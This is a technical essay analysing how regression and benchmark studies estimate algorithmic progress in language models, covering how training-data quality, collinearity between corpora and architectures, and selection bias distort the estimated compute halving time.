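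Better text could also lower the limit that loss approaches with unlimited training. Given enough court judgments, a model trained only on them would predict them very well, but it would never learn how a Wikipedia article on beetles usually begins. Its loss on Wikipedia would level off well above that of a perfect predictor. Adding Wikipedia articles to the training data would lower that limit, which no increase in effective tokens can do. The preferred equation sets E to zero and has no separate limit for each training corpus, so such a gain would end up in the other coefficients, including the yearly ones.

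*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives some evidence that corpora differ in more than their effective length. It examines how a model's loss on its training text relates to its loss on other tests, starting from a standard transformer and changing one thing at a time. Changing the training data shifted this relationship most. Changing the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), the model size, the context length or the optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, also had little or no effect.

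This result also suggests a possible way around the identification problem. If corpora shift the relationship between training loss and test loss but methods don't, recording both losses for every model might help separate the effects of corpora and methods. This would be hard to do with historical models, because training losses on different corpora aren't directly comparable. It also can't fix the existing estimate, because the regression's sample has only test perplexities.

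### Getting closer to the test

A model whose training text resembles Wikipedia will tend to do well on WikiText, even if it is no better at anything else. If corpora came to resemble the tests more closely over the years, the regression would record the change as algorithmic progress.

An experiment in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and identical architectures on three corpora: the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, code and Wikipedia; Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages; and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They cut each corpus to about 40 gigabytes and removed passages that shared a run of 13 words with the test texts, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers.

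| Training text | WikiText perplexity | Perplexity on last words of passages (LAMBADA) | Loss on the Pile's test text, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 0.94 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 1.33 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 19.84 | 1.13 |

Lower is better in every column. The models have the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text. Switching from CC-100 to the Pile lowers WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop in loss of ln(8.27/5.59), or about 0.39 nats. At the 10% yearly fall in perplexity that Ho and colleagues estimate, this equals 3.7 years of algorithmic progress. With a halving time of 8.4 months, it would look like a 40-fold reduction in compute. Switching from raw Common Crawl to the Pile lowers loss by 0.74 nats, or about seven years of progress.

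In an appendix, Ho and colleagues attribute the drop from 8.27 to 5.59 to including Wikipedia and other high-quality data in a training set of fixed size. That is a little misleading, because the experiment compares two different corpora, not one corpus with and without Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up only 1.53% of the Pile by weight. The drop of 0.39 nats therefore combines the benefit of resembling the test data with the benefit of every other difference between the Pile and filtered web pages.

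The other columns show that the three corpora have no fixed order of quality. CC-100 beats raw Common Crawl on WikiText but loses to it on the Pile's test text, and it slightly beats the Pile on LAMBADA. Gao and colleagues suspect CC-100's filter, which scores each page with a language model trained on Wikipedia and discards pages that are too hard or too easy for the model to predict. This removes much of the variety.

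CC-100 does better than raw Common Crawl on WikiText, and the same filter may be part of the reason, perhaps by making the corpus more like Wikipedia. Resemblance to Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, though, because raw Common Crawl does better than CC-100 on the Wikipedia articles in the Pile's test text, at 1.03 bits per byte against 1.18. Small differences between the two tests may also matter, even though both use Wikipedia articles.

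The benefit of switching from CC-100 to the Pile also depends on the test text. The switch lowers the loss by about 8% on the Pile's web pages, 24% on its Wikipedia articles and 66% on its computer code, and no single value of q can describe all three. A halving time estimated from Wikipedia and newspaper text therefore measures progress at predicting that sort of text, and the rate for code could be very different.

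Ho and colleagues expect this to distort the 8.4 months only slightly, and they consider the direction ambiguous. Early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which is closer to the test text than most of the web is. Later models that trained on large general corpora lost that advantage, so their scores understate how good their methods are, and progress looks slower. But large corpora often contain Wikipedia, which makes later models look better. The team thinks the most visible result is a few models, such as GPT-2, with unusually poor WikiText scores, from the time when developers had moved to large corpora but did not yet routinely include Wikipedia.

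Their point about direction is convincing, but their reason for expecting a small effect is less so. In the March version, they argue that most models in the sample had trained on large general corpora, so only a minority had the early models' advantage. The conference version, however, reports that about 85% had trained on the benchmark's training text. Both can be true if many models trained first on a general corpus and then on the benchmark's training text. In that case, a better reason to expect a small effect is that most of the models had seen text very like the test.

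If perplexity fell by 10% a year, the loss would fall by 1.16 nats over the 11 years of the sample. If all the earliest models had trained on text like CC-100 and all the latest on text like the Pile, the change of corpus would account for about a third of that, which is a rough upper limit on the distortion. The real distortion is probably much smaller, since many early models trained on text that suited the test better than either corpus does, and it may well run in the opposite direction.

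### Models left out of the sample

Besides distilled models, Ho and colleagues excluded retrieval models, which look up passages in a stored text collection when making predictions. Such a model can use far more text than it trained on, and D would not normally include the stored collection. The team also excluded models that keep a cache of recent words, models compressed or pruned after training, and models with architectures found by automated search. They said they excluded these models because such models probably follow different scaling laws, and in particular may need a different balance between parameters and data.

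Distilled models further complicate the idea of effective compute. Ho explains in his essay for Epoch AI that distillation lets a small training run approach the performance of an earlier, larger one. If the largest existing model used 10²⁵ operations, distillation could reproduce much of its ability with less compute, but it wouldn't let a developer with 10²⁵ operations train something better. The saving also depends on what is counted, because researchers usually include the compute for the small model but not for the large model that produced its training text.

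## Datasets, architectures and release dates that changed together

If researchers found out which corpus each of the 231 models was trained on and added it to the regression, the effects of training data and method would be identified, because each would have its own variable. The effects could still be very hard to estimate, because developers tended to change both at once. A typical model from 2023 had both a newer architecture and a newer corpus than a typical model from 2014. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, which means that explanatory variables move together so closely that a regression can't estimate their separate effects precisely.

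Collinearity comes from the sample, unlike the identification failure, which comes from the equation. Adding a few dozen models with unusual combinations, such as old architectures trained on new text, could fix the collinearity without changing the equation.

### One combination per generation

The following table shows a few language models from different years, with very rough compute figures. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

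| Year | Model | Architecture | Training text | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A typical LSTM | Recurrent network | Penn Treebank, about a million words | 10¹⁶ |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | WebText, pages linked from Reddit | 10²¹ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Much larger transformer | Filtered Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | Smaller transformer, more text | MassiveText: web pages, books, news and code | 6 × 10²³ |
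| 2025 | OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) | Transformer with newer components | Mostly web pages selected by a trained classifier | 10²⁴ |

The table contains only five of the 25 possible combinations of its five architectures and five corpora. It has no LSTM trained on a 2025 corpus, no GPT-2 trained on MassiveText and no 2025 transformer trained only on Penn Treebank. The first and last models differ in every column, so comparing their losses can't show which change mattered.

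Training compute rose along with the other variables. Epoch AI lists a recurrent language model from 2010 at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the compute used for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Here too, the historical data lack informative combinations. For example, Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that they can't show what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

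The real sample is less tidy than the table. Ho and colleagues show that the ratio of parameters to training tokens varied by more than five orders of magnitude, which helps separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. Developers also released models of many sizes in the same year, especially after 2018, which helps separate the effect of compute from that of release date. If later models had done no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should have found little progress. But variation in size doesn't help separate the effect of a new corpus from that of a new architecture.

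Experimenters can create the missing combinations, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does with a grid of seven model recipes and seven corpora. This is harder when old methods were tuned to old datasets, as they often were. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports training an LSTM on C4, a large web corpus, with dropout settings recommended in 2017. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. The LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended settings and 5.9 without dropout. The results of training an old architecture on new text can therefore depend heavily on how much of the old recipe the experimenter keeps.

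### What collinearity does to precision

The usual measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one explanatory variable's variation that the others predict. With only two, it is the square of their correlation. A factor of 10 means the coefficient's variance is ten times what it would be if the variables were unrelated. A confidence interval's width scales with the square root of the variance, so the interval would be about 3.2 times as wide.

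Take a sample of 231 models in which half are transformers and half learned from modern web text. Suppose the two nearly always go together, with equally few exceptions in each direction. The correlation is then 1 minus twice the share of exceptions:

| Correlation | Models with an unusual combination | Variance inflation factor | Interval wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 115 | 1 | 1 |
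| 0.90 | about 12 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | about 6 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.95, only about six models pair old text with a new architecture or the reverse, and the regression relies on them to separate the effects of text and architecture. If two of them happened to be badly tuned, the estimates could change considerably. The other 225 models show how much better the new combination is than the old one, but not how much of the improvement comes from text and how much from architecture.

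Release date also changes with the other variables, so a regression can estimate its coefficient only from the part of the date that those variables don't predict. The most informative models came out much earlier or later than their size would suggest, such as a small model from 2022. A huge model from 2014 would be even more informative, but none was trained.

Collinearity by itself doesn't bias the estimates. If the equation includes all the relevant variables, the coefficients are right on average, and the wide intervals reflect how little the sample can show. Leaving out one of two correlated variables is worse, because the interval may be narrow but centered on the wrong value. The formula for the variance inflation factor applies strictly only to linear regression and is an approximate guide for a nonlinear equation like the scaling law.

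### Signs of trouble in the sample

Ho and colleagues list this problem among their limitations. They write that algorithmic improvements and scaling happened at the same time, so their contributions are hard to separate, and that data from before 2017 is sparse.

The clearest sign of this is the trade-off between the two yearly coefficients, α_year and β_year. Ho and colleagues plotted both for 1,000 random resamples of their models and found a clear negative correlation, though their sum was positive in 95.2% of the resamples. The models show that loss fell over time at a given size, but a small change in the sample is enough to shift the credit for that fall from one coefficient to the other.

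Changes to the equation also move the credit. Ho and colleagues published coefficients for several variants of their March 2024 equation. The coefficients imply these yearly growth rates and halving times:

| Variant | Effective parameters | Effective data | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 0.06 | 0.90 | 8.7 |
| Minimum loss E included | 0.12 | 0.80 | 9.1 |
| All models kept, allowing for similarity within papers | 0.34 | 0.52 | 9.7 |
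| Separate factor for transformers | −0.44 | 1.90 | 5.7 |
| D counted as tokens seen | −0.51 | 3.13 | 3.2 |

Keeping every model from each paper, and allowing for the similarity between them, reduces the data side's share of progress from 94% to 60%. With a separate factor for transformers, parameter efficiency appears to fall by about 36% a year. When D is the number of tokens seen, parameter efficiency falls by 40% a year while data efficiency rises about 23-fold. Errors in the two coefficients are probably offsetting each other, since it is hard to believe that researchers got so much worse at using parameters every year.

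Some of the variation in the table has causes other than collinearity. For example, counting tokens seen changes the meaning of D, and some variants use different models. But the data side's share ranges from 60% to 130%, and several of these variants are reasonable ways to analyse the same history.

Ho and colleagues also left out the transformers to see whether the remaining models showed progress. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for the full sample, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed went up. The interval is hard to interpret because very slow progress gives a large positive halving time and very slow decline gives a large negative one, so a sample consistent with zero progress produces estimates at both extremes.

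Leaving out the transformers roughly halved the sample, which would normally make the interval about 1.4 times as wide. Instead, it is more than six times as wide as the interval for the full sample. Some of the extra width comes from converting rates of progress near zero into halving times, and some probably comes from losing the larger and later models, which leaves less variation in size and date. The similar central estimate is therefore only weak evidence that progress was equally fast without transformers.

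### One new corpus that looks like steady progress

A small example shows how a date coefficient can absorb a single change of corpus. Suppose one model comes out each year from 2016 to 2023, all with the same size, compute and training method. The first four learn from an old corpus and reach a loss of 3.40 nats. In 2020 everyone switches to a better corpus, and the loss drops to 3.00 and stays there. Fitting a straight line to loss and date gives:

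| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fitted line | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.09 | 3.01 | 2.93 |

The regression line falls by 0.076 nats a year. If doubling compute lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, that is equivalent to about 1.5 doublings a year, or halving the compute needed about every eight months. But all the progress came in 2020, and none of it came from better methods. The line also falls by 0.53 nats over the period, more than the actual drop of 0.40. Extending the line to 2026 gives a loss of about 2.70, but the loss will stay at 3.00 unless somebody finds another improvement.

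Adding a variable for the corpus would solve the problem in this example, because the losses contain no random error. The regression would estimate a drop of 0.40 for the new corpus and no effect of the date. Real losses do contain random error, and the correlation of 0.87 between date and corpus gives a variance inflation factor of 4.2. If the random errors were about 0.22 nats, the typical error in the regression by Ho and colleagues, the yearly trend estimated from eight models would be uncertain by roughly 0.14 nats in either direction. That is too imprecise to distinguish a steady trend of 0.076 from no trend.

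With 28 models a year, or 224 in all, the uncertainty would shrink to about 0.026 nats in either direction. A sample about as large as the real one could therefore separate one well-recorded change of corpus from a steady trend. The real effects are harder to separate because corpora, architectures, tokenisers and context lengths all changed within a few years. Each would need its own variable, and each added variable that is correlated with release date leaves less independent variation for estimating the date's effect.

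### Why a good fit does not settle the credit

In the example, date alone accounts for 76% of the variation in loss, even though nothing improved gradually. A high R² means that an equation fits the losses in the sample. Several explanations can fit them almost equally well, so the 91% that Ho and colleagues report for held-out models is not enough to determine which one is right.

Cross-validation has the same limit. It protects well against overfitting, in which an equation fits the quirks of individual models so closely that it predicts new ones badly, but the held-out models come from the same history as the rest. When an analyst removes one transformer trained on modern web text, the sample still contains many others like it, so an equation can predict the removed model's loss well with the improvement attributed to either the transformer or the text.

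An LSTM trained on a 2025 corpus would help separate the effect of training text from that of methods. If text had caused all the improvement, this model would do about as well as a modern one trained on the same corpus, whereas if methods had caused it all, it would do no better than an old LSTM. The sample contains no such model, so cross-validation cannot test either prediction.

Datasets, architectures and release dates changed together, which helps to explain why equations that include algorithmic progress in only the parameter term, only the data term or both predict about equally well. Ho and colleagues also tried an equation with one yearly factor shared by the parameter and data terms, and its error was almost the same as the preferred equation's.

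The penalty on large coefficients can also affect how the regression divides progress between variables. Ho and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one of two strongly correlated variables and push the other's coefficient towards zero. That can improve predictions, but it isn't evidence that the remaining variable was the real cause.

Shapley values don't help either, because they take the fitted equation as given. In an additive equation, the order of the factors makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is its coefficient times the change in that factor, so the shares are arbitrary if the coefficients are.

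Ho and colleagues compare an LSTM from 2016 with a transformer from 2018, and attribute 79.3% of the improvement to more parameters, 18.1% to data efficiency, 2.7% to parameter efficiency and nothing to larger datasets. The most obvious change was the architecture, but it has no share of its own because the equation contains only model size, dataset size and date. A second LSTM with the same size, dataset and date as the transformer would have received the same shares.

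### The combined rate is firmer than its parts

The best reply to this is that a forecaster may not need the separate effects. If two variables always rise together, the sample contains plenty of information about their combined effect, though little about what happens when only one rises.

*Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (Tsao, 2017) shows that a certain weighted average of the coefficients of strongly correlated variables can be estimated accurately even when the individual coefficients can't. The weights depend on how much each variable varies, and the estimate of the average becomes more precise as the correlation rises. *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (Tsao, 2018) gives a simpler version, in which a plain average works if the variables are first rescaled to have the same spread.

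If two rescaled variables have correlation r, the variance of the average of their coefficients is smaller than that of either coefficient by a factor of 2/(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 40 times smaller, so the interval is about 6.3 times narrower.

This is a reason to trust the combined yearly effect of α_year and β_year more than either part. The bootstrap results are consistent with this, since the combined rate was statistically significant and the parts were not. The combined rate is useful for describing how quickly methods, text and testing practice improved together. It can also support a forecast if they keep improving together in the same way.

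It can't show what would happen if good text ran out while methods continued to improve, or if a developer kept its old code and bought a better corpus. It also can't separate the effect of text from that of methods, because each yearly coefficient can include both. The precision applies only to particular combinations of coefficients. Calculating the halving time means dividing each yearly coefficient by an estimated exponent before adding them, so the result isn't the average that Tsao studied. In the variants above, the halving time ranges from 3.2 to 9.7 months.

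That division matters because date and compute are also correlated. Suppose the loss falls by 0.30 nats a year while compute grows 9.5-fold, which is about 3.2 doublings. If each doubling lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, compute accounts for 0.16 nats and the date for 0.14. A year of progress then equals about 2.8 doublings of compute, so the halving time is 4.4 months. If each doubling instead lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, compute accounts for 0.23 nats and the date for 0.07, which gives a halving time of 11.6 months.

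Both versions predict the same loss for any model on the trend. In this case, the regression estimates the total yearly improvement well, but the halving time depends on how much of that improvement it attributes to compute. If it attributes too little to compute, the estimated halving time is too short for two reasons. More of the improvement is attributed to the release date, and each doubling of compute is estimated to reduce loss by less, so the same progress is equivalent to more doublings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the related possibility that steady growth in compute, more than the passage of time, drove much of the measured progress.

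## Bias when developers with better methods choose different amounts of compute

Differences between developers in the same year cause little bias in the regression by Ho and colleagues if they are random. But developers decide how much data and compute to use after finding out how well their methods work, so the differences are probably not random. Whitfill shows that this can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low by a large factor, and adding more models to the dataset doesn't reduce the error.

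### An old problem in economics

Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much a factory's output depends on its inputs. Suppose managers of efficient factories hire more workers because each worker there produces more. If a regression of output on workers doesn't include efficiency, the coefficient on workers combines the effects of both. This is omitted-variable bias, the error in a coefficient when an unmeasured cause is correlated with a measured one. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2023) traces the discussion of this case back to Marschak and Andrews in 1944. *Detecting Learning by Exporting and from Exporters* (2023) notes that economists also call this problem "transmission bias".

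The bias arises because developers learn about their methods before choosing how much compute to use. In the model used in *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation* (Doraszelski and Li, 2025), a firm commits to its capital one period ahead but chooses its more flexible inputs after seeing its current productivity. AI developers similarly try out methods and datasets on small models, then decide how much text and compute to use for the full run. A researcher who later collects published figures sees the size of the full run but not the small experiments.

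### How the bias works

Whitfill simplifies the regression by treating the model as so large that its finite size adds no loss, and by setting the minimum loss E to zero. Only the data term remains. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε_D

Here β is the data exponent, called β_data above. The new term, ε_D, is how far a developer's efficiency is above or below the average for that date, on a logarithmic scale. If ε_D is 0.69, each token has twice the usual effect. Cleaner text or a better training method could cause this.

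The regression has no measure of ε_D, so it fits

ln L = constant − b × ln D − b_year × t

Suppose two developers release models in the same year, one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 400 billion. If the larger corpus is also twice as good per token, the two differ eightfold in effective data. The regression attributes the whole effect to the fourfold difference in tokens, so its estimate of b is 1.5 times the true value (ln 8 / ln 4). If the smaller corpus is twice as good instead, effective data differs only twofold, and the estimate is half the true value.

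For a whole sample, let V be the variance of ln D around its trend over time, and define

k = Cov(ln D, ε_D) / V

Among models from the same date, a dataset 1% larger then goes with efficiency about k% higher. In the example, k is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. If s is the yearly growth rate of datasets, Whitfill's proof shows that in a large sample the coefficients approach

b = β × (1 + k)

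b_year = β_year − β × k × s

Both coefficients are wrong. When k is positive, the regression overestimates the benefit of larger datasets. Since datasets grew over time, it then attributes too much of the yearly improvement to that growth and too little to the date. The estimated rate of progress is b_year divided by b, so it is too low for both reasons. Its error is

bias = −(g_D + s) × k / (1 + k)

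where g_D is the true rate, β_year/β.

According to Whitfill's theorem, the regression understates progress if larger datasets go with better unobserved efficiency, and overstates it if they go with worse efficiency. The theorem assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data helps, and that efficiency improved. It also requires k to be above −1. Below that, a tenfold larger dataset would come with more than tenfold lower efficiency, and the regression would estimate that more data makes models worse.

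The regression still gets the total yearly fall in loss right, because the errors in b and b_year cancel along the trend.

### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the sample by Ho and colleagues. He set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 0.45 per year, or 45%, about half the published estimate. He then gave each model a random ε_D, varied its correlation with dataset size, and repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation:

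| Correlation between dataset size and efficiency | Estimated yearly rate | Doubling time of effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| No bias | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

The last row is close to the rate of 0.90 that Ho and colleagues found, so their result is compatible with progress half as fast and a moderate tendency for developers with better methods to use less data. It is equally compatible with faster progress and the opposite tendency. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, since they depend on how much efficiency varies between developers, which he had to assume.

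They also depend on how closely dataset size follows the date. The estimates in the simulation imply that datasets in the sample grew by about 2.6-fold a year, which makes s about 0.95. Keep that and the true rate of 0.45, and suppose that a typical developer's efficiency differs from the average by a factor of 2.2. The formula then gives these estimates:

| Typical deviation of dataset size from its trend | Estimated rate, correlation 0.5 | Estimated rate, correlation −0.5 |
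|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 7-fold | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 2.7-fold | 0.05 | 1.38 |

Here the correlation is between efficiency and the deviation from the trend. The bias grows as the deviations shrink, because V is in the denominator of k. If dates predicted dataset sizes almost exactly, the regression would have to estimate b from very small deviations, and differences in efficiency could easily have a larger effect than those deviations. Collinearity by itself only makes estimates imprecise, but here it also makes the bias worse.

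### Testing the factor of nine

Whitfill's only evidence about the direction and size of the real bias is the gap between the regression's data exponent, 0.04, and the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found. Their figure comes from training runs that all used a single method, so selection can't bias it. If 0.37 is right and only the exponent is wrong, the published rate of progress is about nine times too high. Correcting both exponents in this way would change the estimated halving time for compute requirements from eight months to about six years.

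Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. But in his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different approaches give similar results. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because all the pre-training estimates he lists are observational, and Whitfill argues that selection affects almost every observational estimate.

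The factor of nine looks much too high, because the two exponents measure different things. The 0.37 describes how fast loss falls towards a floor of 1.82 nats, while the 0.04 comes from an equation with no floor. According to the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a very large model's total loss falls from 2.41 to 1.93 nats as its dataset grows from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the range in the original experiments. An equation without a floor would describe that fall with an exponent of only 0.048.

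Kaplan and colleagues, who also fitted total loss in controlled experiments, found a data exponent of 0.095 for datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The regression's 0.04 is too low by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4 compared with these two figures. Even this comparison is rough, because the 0.04 applies only to the data term, not the whole loss.

Other work confirms that leaving out the floor lowers the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results for six models of different sizes trained on the Pile and found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs both ways and got an exponent for compute of 0.065 with a floor and 0.044 without one.

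Ho and colleagues considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because adding a floor to their regression left the data exponent at 0.040. However, the fitted floor was zero, which can't be right for human text. This suggests the floor can't be estimated from their sample, so the check doesn't rule out that the floor matters. They preferred to explain the gap by the range of scales. The scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann have similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations and diverge outside that range, and most models in the sample are too close to that range for the two laws to be distinguished. This fits well with the floor explanation, since a curve that levels off can look like a much shallower power law over a limited range.

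Whitfill's own formulas give another reason to doubt the factor of nine. If the exponent were 0.37, datasets growing 2.6-fold a year would alone have cut the loss by about 30% a year. In the fitted equation, dataset growth and the date together reduce the data term by only about 7% a year. For both to be true, worse text or methods would have had to cut each token's effect by about half every year. The calculation behind the factor of nine avoids this conclusion only because it corrects b but not b_year, although selection biases both.

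If efficiency did not decline, selection can account for a true exponent of at most about 0.08. This calculation is approximate because it uses coefficients from the full equation in the simplified one, but the gap between 0.08 and 0.37 is large.

Even a much smaller bias could have a large effect. Suppose the true exponent is 0.06, which is within the regression's confidence interval. The same calculation then gives effective data growth of about 0.28 a year instead of 0.90, so the published rate would be about three times the true one. This would require only that, among models from the same date, those trained on twice as much data tended to be about 20% less efficient.

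### Large clean corpora and hard filters

Whitfill writes mainly about algorithms, but ε_D includes text quality, and there are plausible reasons for a correlation in either direction.

A rich developer can afford both a large corpus and the staff to clean it. It can license books, remove duplicates and test many mixtures of sources before the main run. A small university group may have only a small public dataset that nobody has cleaned carefully. Whitfill similarly suggests that skill in handling data tends to go with skill in algorithms. If this pattern dominates, k is positive, and the regression attributes some of the benefit of clean text to dataset size and understates progress.

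Filtering works in the other direction, because a developer that trains on only the best tenth of its web pages has better text but a smaller D. D counts stored tokens, so it stays small even if the developer makes many passes over those pages. Whitfill also gives a competitive reason for a negative correlation. A company that can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset has little incentive to pay for a huge one.

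Compute budgets can strengthen the negative correlation, because the best filter depends on the budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared filters that kept 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a web corpus. The strictest did best in small runs, and looser ones overtook it as compute grew. Under the fitted rule, the best percentage to keep is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is training compute in operations. This gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 40% at 10²⁴. Developers who followed this rule would use larger but less selective datasets in larger runs. The shift toward looser filters was much more gradual when the extra compute went only into more tokens for a model of fixed size.

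Another reason to loosen a filter is that a strict one leaves less data, so a long training run repeats each example more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) trained models on pairs of images and captions from a pool of 128 million. A filter that kept about 10% of the pool raised average accuracy by 7.5% when training processed 128 million examples. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool did better, because the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reports a similar result for language models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, and concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

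These experiments show what developers should do, but many developers in the 2012–2023 sample probably chose filters by habit or copied them from earlier work. The sign of k in that sample is therefore unknown, and it may have changed as developers moved from small standard datasets to web text they filtered themselves.

### Random assignment or an instrument

Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to run experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. If the number of tokens for each method is random, better methods won't systematically get larger or smaller datasets, so k is zero apart from chance. Researchers could also assign corpora at random and measure their effect separately. But developers are unlikely to randomize the size of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so these experiments will mostly be small. Their results may not hold at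 larger scales, where some improvements have different effects.

The other remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes how much compute or data developers use but is unrelated to how good their methods are. The researcher then estimates the benefit of scale only from the variation that the instrument causes. Doraszelski and Li give the example of a random shock to the price that one firm pays for an input. For AI, this might be a sudden price rise at one cloud provider that forces its customers to train smaller models than they had planned. The shock would have to affect only some developers, since the regression could hardly distinguish a price rise for everyone from the effect of the date.

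Even this example is doubtful, because a developer that loses half its compute may respond by filtering its text more strictly. The price shock would then change data quality as well as quantity, making the instrument invalid. A hardware failure that cut a run short after the developer had fixed its corpus would avoid this problem, but stopping early can itself raise the loss, because developers usually plan to make progressively smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run. Even a perfect instrument for dataset size would correct only the combined rate g_D, without separating the effect of better text from that of better methods.

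Economists have had decades to look for instruments of this kind, and Doraszelski and Li write that finding them is widely thought to be "difficult, or perhaps even impossible". Their own method allows the instrument to be correlated with productivity, as long as the correlation disappears after controlling for the firm's past inputs and prices. But the method requires repeated records of the same firms, and they test it on simulated data for 5,000 firms over 20 periods, while Ho and colleagues had about 231 models.

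## Estimates from benchmark scores

The regressions described so far measure how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text. Most people who use AI care more about whether it can answer a question or fix a program. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks scored by the share a model gets right. Benchmarks tend to give higher estimates of algorithmic progress. The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3-fold a year, while central estimates from benchmarks range from 3.5-fold to almost 60-fold a year.

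Some of the gap comes from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but the text-loss regression leaves it out. Training data can also raise a benchmark score in more ways than it can lower the loss on Wikipedia articles.

### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark that defeats one year's models may be trivial for models released two years later, so no single test covers a long period well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. They choose the values that best reproduce the known scores under the formula

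score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change the predicted scores, so the team fixed the scale by setting α to 1 and D to 0 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%.

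The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and every model has scores on at least four. Some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, which makes it possible to place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale. The formula includes neither dates nor compute, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of these estimates, on a different scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

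### A slope from models with the same recipe

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues relate capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is called the model's algorithmic quality. Each estimate of k comes from a single family of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 or LLaMA 3.1), on the assumption that models in a family share the same algorithms and data and differ only in compute. The average k is 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

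They then use k to calculate b for every other model by subtracting k × ln F from its capability. Among leading models that they did not classify as distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is a halving time of just under five months.

Keeping the recipe fixed removes one source of bias. If all the models in a family train on the same corpus, the slope for compute doesn't include gains from better text.

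But data quality is still part of b. Suppose better text multiplies effective compute by q and better methods multiply it by u. Then

C = k × ln(F × q × u) + constant

so b equals k × (ln q + ln u) plus the constant. If a developer finds text that is worth a threefold increase in compute and changes nothing else, b rises by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18. At 0.297 a year, this looks like seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. As with loss on fixed text, the calculation identifies only the product of q and u.

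The largest source of uncertainty is k, because the three families disagree:

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

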